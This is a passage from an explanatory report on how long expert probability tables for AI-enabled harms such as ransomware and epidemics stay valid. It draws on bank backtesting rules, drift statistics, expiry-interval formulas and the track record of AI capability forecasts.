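Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day is an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, which is about a year. With a correct model, the average is 2.5, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ exceptions is

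$$P(k)=\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k}.$$

The formula gives probabilities of 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4% for zero, one, two, three and four exceptions, a total of 89.2%. A correct model therefore produces five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years.

Four or fewer exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (which the Basel Committee now calls amber), and ten or more in the red zone. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities below for a correct model and two that underestimate losses. The model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, and the one with 97% coverage has three times as many.

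| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Correct model (99%) | 98% coverage | 97% coverage | Capital multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Yellow (amber) | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 1.70–1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

No single cut-off reliably separates correct models from inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one correct model in nine and still accept 44% of the models with 98% coverage. If they waited for ten, they would almost never reject a correct model, but they would accept 97% of those with 98% coverage. The Basel Committee therefore uses the yellow zone for results that could come from either a correct or an inaccurate model, and supervisors ask the bank for more information before they act.

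Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier on a bank's modelled capital requirement rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten. Leaving aside other adjustments, a modelled amount of $100 million would lead to a requirement of $150 million, $170 million or $200 million. The first increase roughly corrects the error that five exceptions suggest. Five exceptions in 250 days is 98% coverage, and if losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or may forbid the bank to use the model.

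This graded response would suit a table of AI risk probabilities. The table's owner could add a safety margin and start an inquiry after a weak signal, and withdraw the table only after a strong one. The owner would then need a replacement. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the standardised approach, a set of formulas that supervisors provide, but nobody provides a standard AI risk table.

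The Basel Committee also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't calculate the loss estimate or the actual result, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The owner of an AI risk table could similarly treat the trigger as having fired if nobody has tested an important new AI model within a set time.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. Over ten separate years, a correct model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once (1 − 0.892¹⁰). The US Code of Federal Regulations requires a count every quarter, over the preceding 250 business days, which creates still more opportunities for a false alarm. The test also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent, but a market crisis can produce several in one week. The 2011 American guidance therefore recommends checking whether exceptions cluster.

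The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1996 that no setting would catch every bad model without also raising many false alarms. It still preferred a clear but imperfect test to relying on judgement alone. With such a test, a supervisor who knows the false alarm rate can also respond to a yellow result without assuming that the model is wrong.

### Measures of drift

Counting exceptions takes time, so banks also check whether the people or transactions in a model still resemble those in the data behind it. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the population into bands and compares each band's old share $e_i$ with its new share $a_i$:

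$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

The index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose that 50% of ransomware victims were small firms, 30% medium and 20% large when a panel met, and that a year later the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. The PSI is then 0.054 + 0 + 0.084, or about 0.14.

By custom, analysts treat a PSI below 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate and anything higher as a major shift. Neither the American guidance nor SS1/23 prescribes these cut-offs, and they don't account for sample size. If nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly $(B-1)(1/N+1/M)$, where $B$ is the number of bands and $N$ and $M$ are the sizes of the two samples. With three bands, that is 0.0004 when each sample has 10,000 borrowers. It is 0.10 when each has 40 ransomware victims, so chance alone would often trigger an investigation. An AI table's owner should work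 out the false alarm rate for the data at hand before adopting the cut-offs.

Some other drift measures do have official cut-offs. The Basel Committee requires banks to compare two versions of each trading desk's daily profit, one from the risk model and one from the desk's own pricing systems. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two versions agree in ranking the days from best to worst, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is red, and must use the standardised approach, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. These cut-offs apply to 250 days of data and, like the PSI's, don't transfer to other samples.

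All of these measures can miss a change in the probabilities themselves. If gangs became twice as successful against each kind of firm but the mix of victims stayed the same, the PSI would still be zero. A table can also stay accurate after a large shift in the mix, if its probabilities still hold for every group.

### Why ten quiet years are weak evidence

Outcomes analysis needs outcomes, and the most serious harms produce almost none. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached a certain level of skill in virology. Suppose AI reaches that level and ten years pass without such an epidemic. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.997¹⁰, or 97.0%, if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 0.985¹⁰, or 86.0%, if it is 1.5%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence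 favours one estimate over the other, is

$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^{10}\approx 1.13.$$

Someone who started with even odds between the two estimates would end up at 53 to 47 in favour of the lower one. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 247 years without an epidemic, assuming the risk stayed constant. An epidemic would be more informative, favouring the higher estimate by a factor of five, but by then the table would have failed to serve its purpose.

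The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when economic conditions are good, and that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them. Similarly, an AI company that wants to release a model has little reason to question a low risk probability in an expert table. After several years without an incident, it can also cite that record in support, even though the record is very weak evidence that the risk is low rather than five times as high.

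Banks face a milder version of this problem with loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default. The Basel Committee accepts that backtesting may be weak in such cases and suggests that banks pool data, combine similar groups of borrowers, or compare their estimates with outside ratings, expert judgements and bond prices. If an estimate is too unreliable to use directly, banks can calculate capital from its upper bound. Where defaults are rare because someone usually rescues the borrower, they can use a fall to the lowest rating short of default as a stand-in.

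That last idea has a counterpart in AI risk, because foiled attacks and near misses are more common than disasters. Insurers and security companies could also pool their data, since each has only part of it. But the Committee still requires banks to base their estimates at least partly on historical experience, rather than purely on judgement. The upper rows of an AI table can't meet that requirement, because they describe capabilities that no attacker has yet had.

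### Quantities that could be tested instead

The 2011 guidance partly solves the problem of checking models that predict far ahead. Banks should still backtest them over the full period, but should also use "early warning" measures that start shortly after the model enters use. For an AI risk table, the natural measures are the factors the experts estimated, because many concern events far more common than the final harm.

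In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, the no-AI baseline implies 2,000 attacks a year, of which about 128 succeed. A rise of 10%, or 200 attacks, would stand out if attacks occurred independently, because the yearly count should then vary by only about 45 in either direction. But attackers copy one another and many victims don't report attacks, so the count is much noisier. A rise would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect better AI, more gangs or a new duty to report. A steady source, such as one insurer's claims per thousand customers, would be more useful than a national total whose definitions change.

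Controlled trials can test the success rate of a single step. Suppose the table gives models at a certain level a 60% chance of gaining initial access, but the true figure is now 75%. Testers use such a model to attack 40 copies of a typical small firm's network and get into 30. This result favours 75% over 60% by a likelihood ratio of about 7. The trial might take a few weeks, and it provides much stronger evidence than ten years without an epidemic can provide for choosing between the two epidemic estimates.

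The owner can also set a trigger for such a trial in advance, with error rates from the binomial distribution.

| Investigate if at least this many of 40 attempts succeed | False alarm if the true rate is 60% | Missed change if the true rate is 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 7% | 28% |
| 30 | 4% | 42% |

With about 100 attempts, both error rates would fall to around 5%. These figures are illustrative and assume that each attempt is independent, but forty attacks by the same team on identical networks are not independent. Varying the networks and the testers would make the attempts more independent.

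Later steps are harder to test because fewer attempts reach them. With the no-AI values, 100 attempts would produce about 60 cases of initial access. The attackers would run their own code in about 30 of these, gain administrator rights in about 21 and try to spread to other machines in about 18. It takes less work to start some trials in the middle, by giving the testers administrator rights on one machine and measuring how often they spread from there.

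Trials hold defences fixed, whereas real firms change theirs. Banks face a similar problem in trading, because a day's profits partly reflect deals made after the model produced its estimate. The Basel Committee therefore requires two backtests, one with actual profits and one with the profits the bank would have made if its positions had stayed unchanged since the previous evening. The second isolates the model's errors, while the first can reveal risks outside its calculations. For an AI risk table, trials can serve as the fixed-position test and field data as the actual-profit test. If testers succeed 75% of the time but the rate in an insurer's records is still 60%, the table's owner would have to find out whether defences have improved or gangs have been slow to adopt the AI model, because slow adopters could still start using it within the table's validity period.

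For the rarest harms, even this approach cannot measure some factors. A laboratory trial can measure how often novices complete a harmless stand-in for one step in making a pathogen, but not how many people will try to cause an epidemic. If the trial shows that novices now complete the step twice as often, the owner has good reason to revise that factor but much less reason to be confident about the total.

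## Choosing a calendar expiry date

For factors that nobody can test, the owner of a risk table may have to rely on an expiry date. Before choosing the number of months, the owner has to decide when the period starts, what happens when it ends, whether every row expires on the same date, and who may grant an extension.

### When the clock starts and what it stops

If the elicitors close their evidence file on 1 March, the experts give their last estimates on 12 April and the table is published on 1 June, a six-month validity period could end on 1 September, 12 October or 1 December, depending on which date it starts from. Publication is the worst starting point, because an owner could hold back a finished table for a year and still release it with six months of validity. The evidence cut-off is the strictest and usually the best, since a table becomes outdated as the world changes from what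 the experts knew. The date of the last estimates is defensible if the elicitors ask the experts in the second round what has changed since the file closed, and record the answers. Otherwise, an AI model released on 20 March may have influenced some experts and not others.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the voluntary safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, has a similar rule for the company's regular Risk Reports. Since 8 July 2026, each report has had a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must be complete up to that date and may include later information without promising completeness. The February version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required each report to cover every model on public release when the report was published. Anthropic made the change partly so that staff wouldn't have to work in very recent developments at short notice.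 A risk table could also print its coverage and publication dates, but an elicitation that takes eight weeks can't meet a 30-day limit if the evidence file closes at the start.

An expiry date can end the table's use or only prompt a review. If it only prompts a review and nobody acts, the old numbers stay in use indefinitely. Ending the table's use prevents this, but a company that must decide on a release the day after expiry will then rely on some other estimate, and a manager's private guess may well be worse than a panel's seven-month-old estimate. Two dates are a reasonable compromise. On the earlier date, someone asks a few of the original experts whether they would still give the same numbers. On the later date, the table lapses, and until a new one arrives, anyone who needs a figure uses the one a row higher than the model's score warrants and says so.

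Using one expiry date for all the rows is simplest and usually right. Experts compare the rows as they fill them in, so re-eliciting only one row can make the table inconsistent. In the malware table, a new estimate of 52% for a model that solves Unbreakable would exceed the old 50% for a model that solves the harder Just Another Pickle Jail. This would imply that a more capable model helps the gang less, which nobody believes.

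Columns can have separate expiry dates, because their evidence ages at different speeds. A survey of recovery costs may come out once a year, while a new model could change the chance of initial access within weeks. But a total that multiplies the factors should expire as soon as any of them does, which may be sooner than one would expect from looking at each factor alone. If ten factors each independently have a 1-in-120 chance of going stale in a given month, the chance that at least one goes stale that month is about 1 in 12.

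Nobody who wants to use the table, or who pays for its replacement, should be able to extend the date alone. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and that October it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The explanation is plausible and the company disclosed the lapse itself, but it missed its own deadline and then doubled the interval. Under the current policy, the board must approve any such change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so staff who are running late can't give themselves more time.

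A table's owner could allow one extension, no longer than the lead time, if someone outside the project approves it before the expiry date and gives written reasons. A permanently longer interval would apply only from the next table onwards.

### Two formulas for the interval

Assume that a sound table goes stale at a constant monthly rate $h$. The chance that it is still sound after $t$ months is then $e^{-ht}$. The owner can use $h$ to choose an expiry date that either minimises cost or caps the chance of relying on a stale table.

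To minimise cost, let $c$ be the cost of a renewal and $L$ the monthly loss from using a stale table. An owner who renews every $T$ months spends $c/T$ a month on renewals. If $hT$ is well below 1, the chance that the table is stale rises from zero to about $hT$ over the period and averages about $hT/2$. The average monthly cost is therefore

$$C(T)\approx\frac{c}{T}+\frac{hLT}{2}.$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

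$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}.$$

Suppose $c$ is $10,000 (SaferAI's figure), and assume $h$ is 1/12 and $L$ is $20,000 a month. An insurer could lose that much if it expected $100,000 a month in ransomware claims and a stale table made its premiums 20% too low. The formula gives $T=\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5 months (about 3.85 without the approximation). At 3.5 months, renewals and stale months each cost about $2,900 a month.

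Doubling or halving the optimal interval raises the average cost by only 25%, so the exact interval matters fairly little. Because $T$ depends on the square root of $h$, an estimate of $h$ that is wrong by a factor of four makes $T$ wrong by a factor of two.

Some owners can't put a price on a stale table but can say how likely staleness may become before they stop trusting the numbers. If they cap that chance at $a$, they need $1-e^{-hT}\le a$, so the longest permissible interval is

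$$T=\frac{-\ln(1-a)}{h}.$$

With $h$ at 1/12 and a cap of 10%, the formula gives an interval of about 1.3 months, or 38 days. It omits the cost of a panel and the loss from a stale table, so it can give an interval that nobody would pay for. A 1.3-month interval would minimise cost only if a stale table cost its user about $150,000 a month.

| Illustration with $h$ = 1/12 | Minimising cost | Capping staleness at 10% |
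| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity period | 3.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Chance that the table is stale on its last day | 25% | 10% |
| Renewals per year | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Yearly spending on panels | $35,000 | $95,000 |

### What an eight-week lead time does

The table above assumes that a new set of estimates is ready on the day the old one expires. SaferAI's panel took eight weeks, or about 1.8 months, so the owner has to start the next panel well before expiry.

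If the interval starts at the last estimates, the lead time affects only the planning. With the 3.5-month interval, the owner starts the next panel about seven weeks after the previous one finishes and has a panel running slightly more than half the time. With the 1.3-month interval, the next panel has to start about 18 days before the current one finishes. The owner would then need two sets of experts, and the second set would start work before anyone had seen the first set's results.

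Counting the table's age from the evidence cut-off makes the problem worse. If the evidence file closes at the start of the eight-week lead time, the table is 1.8 months old on its first day of use and already has a 14% chance of being stale. A 10% cap cannot be met, because the table would expire before it was finished. One month of use would raise the chance to 21%. The owner can raise the cap, cut the lead time to well below 38 days, or give the experts late evidence before the second round and count the table's age from then.

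The cost formula still works here. The extra age adds about $3,100 a month to the expected loss at any interval, so the cheapest interval is still roughly 3.5 months. The average cost, however, rises from about $5,800 to $8,900 a month. A faster panel would therefore save money even if the owner didn't renew the table more often.

Some owners will wait for the expiry date before they start a new panel. If they retire the old table on that date, they have no table 35% of the time with a 3.5-month interval and 59% of the time with a 1.3-month one. If they extend the old table for eight weeks instead, the chance that a 3.5-month table is stale by the end of its use rises from 25% to 36%.

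A cheaper review allows more frequent dates. Suppose that three of the original experts can tell for $1,000 whether the table is still valid. Using that figure for $c$ gives about 1.1 months between checks, and the owner pays for a full panel only when they find that it isn't. However, this works only if the experts reliably notice when the table is out of date, and they may be slow to reject numbers they gave themselves.

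### Why the inputs are hard to know

An owner could estimate $h$ by counting how many past renewals found a stale table. Suppose that one of four renewals, held six months apart, finds the table stale. The best estimate of $h$ is then $-\ln(0.75)/6$, or about 0.048, so a table would last 21 months on average. But with only four renewals, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of staleness after six months runs from 0.6% to 81%. With the same $c$ and $L$ as before, the cost formula then gives a renewal interval anywhere from about two to 31 months. After two years and $40,000, the owner would still have little idea how often to renew.

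The assumption of a constant $h$ may also be wrong. If staleness comes from many small changes that add up, a new table is fairly unlikely to go stale soon, and the risk grows with age. If the monthly chance of going stale rises in proportion to the table's age, and the average time to staleness is still 12 months, a 10% cap allows 4.4 months instead of 1.3. But if staleness comes mainly from major AI releases, a two-week-old table can go stale as easily as a ten-month-old one, and no interval based on age alone will fit well.

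Two users of the same table can have different values of $h$ because their decisions depend on different thresholds. If the probability is 55%, as in the top row of the malware table, a small rise would change the decision of a company that restricts a model at 60% or more, while a company that does so at 90% can ignore fairly large errors. The publisher doesn't know its readers' thresholds, so it can give the date of the evidence and suggest an expiry date, but a reader whose threshold is close to the table's probability should set an earlier one.

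$L$ varies even more. It is close to zero for a reader who uses the table as background for a talk. For an AI company, $L$ may be zero for months while no decision is pending, then very large on the day the company releases a model. Averaging that loss over the year gives a number for the formula but leaves out when the table needs to be right. If $L$ were $2 million a month, the formula would give about ten days, far less than the lead time. The company should then check the table before each release decision instead of trying to run panels every ten days.

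The formula uses the same $L$ whether a table overstates or understates the risk, but the two errors have different consequences. Overstating the risk may delay a useful model or make insurance too expensive, while understating it may lead to the release of a dangerous model. Owners who worry mainly about understated risk could use a higher $L$. They could also add a safety margin that grows as the table ages, which costs less than a new panel.

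When $L$ is below $ch$, about $833 a month with these inputs, a permanently stale table costs its user less than any schedule of panels would. The user should then stop renewing the table and mark it as a historical document.

### Intervals in current AI rules

Current rules for AI companies set review intervals for documents that may contain or use expert estimates. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. With six months between reports and a 30-day gap before publication, a reader may be relying on information about seven months old.

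Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety rules as published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It must also assess its overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

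| Document | Longest regular interval | What can bring the work forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | 6 months | A much more capable or riskier model, through a separate analysis |
| EU Model Report, for a developer's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | Reason to think that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds |
| EU safety framework assessment | 12 months | Reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that the developer isn't following it |

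The Code lets a developer skip the six-month update in three cases: the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report; a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month; or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The second exception avoids duplicate work. The first would be a mistake for an expert table, because the harm from an unchanged model can still rise or fall. The Code partly covers this by requiring an update after serious incidents or when developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, but this only works if somebody notices them.

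Its rule on lateness is a better model for table owners. A developer may deliver a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risks. An owner who needs more time for a panel could likewise publish a short note, before the old table expires, on what has changed.

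California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulate developers of the most advanced models. Commentators commonly describe both as requiring a yearly review of the developer's safety framework, but a company subject to either law should check the interval in the statute. A yearly review of the framework would not by itself set an expiry date for the expert probabilities behind it.

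Neither Anthropic's policy nor the EU Code sets a separate expiry date for expert probabilities. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate". It also lets them reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Murray and colleagues link their estimates to benchmark scores partly to make their models more future-proof, because a new AI model then needs only a new score, not a new panel. A developer could therefore test a model in September, look up its score in a table from the previous spring and publish a report dated October. Readers might assume that the probabilities were as recent as the report. The developer could prevent this by printing the panel's evidence cut-off next to every probability it takes from the table.

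The Code requires a developer's framework to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This estimate is a forecast of timing rather than harm, and the company can revise it during the yearly assessment.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code itself at least every two years. This longer cycle suits procedural rules, which change more slowly than the estimates made under them.

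The interval of three to six months is close to the 3.5 months from the cost formula, but the match doesn't support either figure. The formula used invented values of $h$ and $L$, and the companies and regulators chose their intervals for documents that draw mostly on model tests. A developer that already publishes a report every six months could still save some work by having its expert table expire just before each report is due.

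### What fixed dates do well and badly

A fixed expiry date triggers a review without anyone having to detect a change first. It makes someone look at parts that nobody has flagged, like Borssele's outdated release model, and at gradual changes in crime or defence that never produce an event large enough to report.

Outsiders can also check a date without judging the science. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not of the substance. Such an auditor can tell whether a panel finished by 1 October, but would struggle to tell whether a change in attackers' methods was "material". The company's three-day delay in 2024 came to light because the policy set an exact interval.

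Calendar dates also make budgeting easier. An owner who renews the table every March and September can book experts months ahead, which matters when most of those invited decline. The owner can also settle the cost before anyone knows whether the new numbers will be convenient. With an event trigger, the owner may have to request the money in the same week that the company is keen to release a model.

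The main objection is that experts can renew a table without rethinking it. If they see their old answers and have only an afternoon for the task, they may copy most of them. Anthropic found that its three-month interval made teams concentrate on frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough testing and better methods. Too short an interval could likewise leave expert panels no time to replace a weak benchmark or reconsider the steps of the attack. The table's owner can reduce the risk of copying by asking experts for fresh estimates before showing them the old ones, and by asking for a written reason even when a number stays the same.

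Many renewals will also replace tables that are still sound. With $h$ at 1/12, this would be true of about three quarters of tables replaced after 3.5 months, and of nine in ten under a 10% cap. These renewals still help the owner estimate $h$, but each costs $10,000 and introduces some noise of its own.

People can also plan around an expiry date they know in advance. A company that expects worse numbers from the next panel could bring a release forward to the last week before the old table expires. It would be better to require a quick check with some of the experts before any major release, however recent the table is, than to require that the table have at least a month left on the day of the decision. The one-month rule would only make the deadline a month earlier.

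Finally, a calendar expiry date stays fixed even if the table goes stale early. With the 3.5-month interval, a stale table stays in use for about 1.8 months on average before it is replaced. If a table expires on 1 October and a new model passes its top row on 3 August, the calendar alone would keep the table in use for another eight weeks.

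## How far the forecasting record supports shorter validity periods

Both formulas for the interval need the rate $h$ at which a table goes stale, and an owner with four past renewals can barely estimate it. The record of AI forecasts might substitute for a longer renewal history. AI systems have often reached a given test score years earlier than forecasters expected. This supports shorter validity periods for expert estimates about AI only if forecasting errors are as one-sided as people believe, and if errors about dates are evidence of errors in conditional probabilities.

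### The misses of 2022

In August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered cash prizes for forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on recognising actions in video was somewhat faster than forecast, and progress on classifying deliberately distorted images somewhat slower.

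Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, but that doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which used software without that limit. The 50.3% accuracy that models reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Luck explains part of the forecasting error. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts resolved. The best score before then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, this well-known underestimate would have been a slight overestimate.

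Forecasts for the second year were mixed in accuracy. By June 2023 the leading MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places this at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had expected slightly more than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again gave almost no chance to the actual MMLU score.

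In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results in AI.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
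| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

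The superforecasters had trouble with AI partly because of a few weeks of news. In their first round, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the leading MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They hadn't foreseen Minerva, and Steinhardt suspects that the AI experts did better partly because they heard about it in time. Showing a risk panel late evidence before its final round would prevent such errors, whatever the table's expiry date.

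### The biorisk study

The forecasting error that matters most for risk tables comes from a study that asked for both a date and a conditional risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate.

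In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each of which supposed that AI had a particular capability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert gave 0.3% a year with no condition and 1.5% if AI matched that team, which are the figures in the earlier epidemic example. The superforecasters' results were similar.

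The median respondent expected AI to reach the mark after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, then checked and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also passed another of the thirteen marks, on long written questions about creating biological threats.

Part of the respondents' error was about what was already true when they were surveyed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the test was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The respondents also had no measured score for human teams, because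 that comparison came as a follow-up to the survey, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They therefore had to guess both how good AI would become and how good the best team was, and could get the date wrong by overrating the virologists.

For a user of these numbers, o3 changed the row to read, from 0.3% to 1.5%, without testing the 1.5% itself.

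The 0.3%, by contrast, includes each expert's guess about how fast AI would improve. Suppose an expert gave AI a 10% chance of reaching the mark in time, with a yearly risk of 1.5% if it did and 0.17% if it didn't. The unconditional risk is then 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. Once AI has passed the mark, that expert's answers imply 1.5%, so the 0.3% is out of date. Errors in the capabilities forecast carry over into an unconditional estimate, so the case for expiring it early is strong. SaferAI's no-AI baseline doesn't have this weakness, since it leaves AI out.

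### Newer panels and a faster trend

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

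The test behind this apparent miss of several years was small, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The hard section had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, and because the forecast was about the best score of any model, a lucky run counts permanently.

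In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, that was almost 90% of the rise the experts had expected by December.

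In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure repeated in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would multiply by 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

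AISI warns that its curve describes past results and is not a prediction, so the revision isn't a failed forecast in the way the MATH result was. The estimate rests on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Still, leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one release explains the change. The starting year can matter as much as the newest data. A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the doubling time at 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months from 2024.

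### Forecasts that came close or ran ahead

The best evidence on the other side is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Leading score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
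| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. FrontierMath was difficult to forecast because the score had to rise twentyfold from its starting point, although some forecasters answered after OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24%.

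The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, the benchmark behind the malware table. Epoch AI infers from respondents' written reasons that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The second mistake was about what companies would disclose, so it isn't evidence of how well respondents understood AI's abilities. The size of the error also depends on whose scores are counted. The same forecast was nearly perfect by the lower count mentioned earlier, which ended 2025 at about 60%.

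These forecasters differed from a typical risk panel. Most heard about the survey from AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That expectation doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, since respondents who expected such machines later did about as well, and if anything slightly better.

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Murray and colleagues' tables contain expert estimates of effects of this kind, which forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated.

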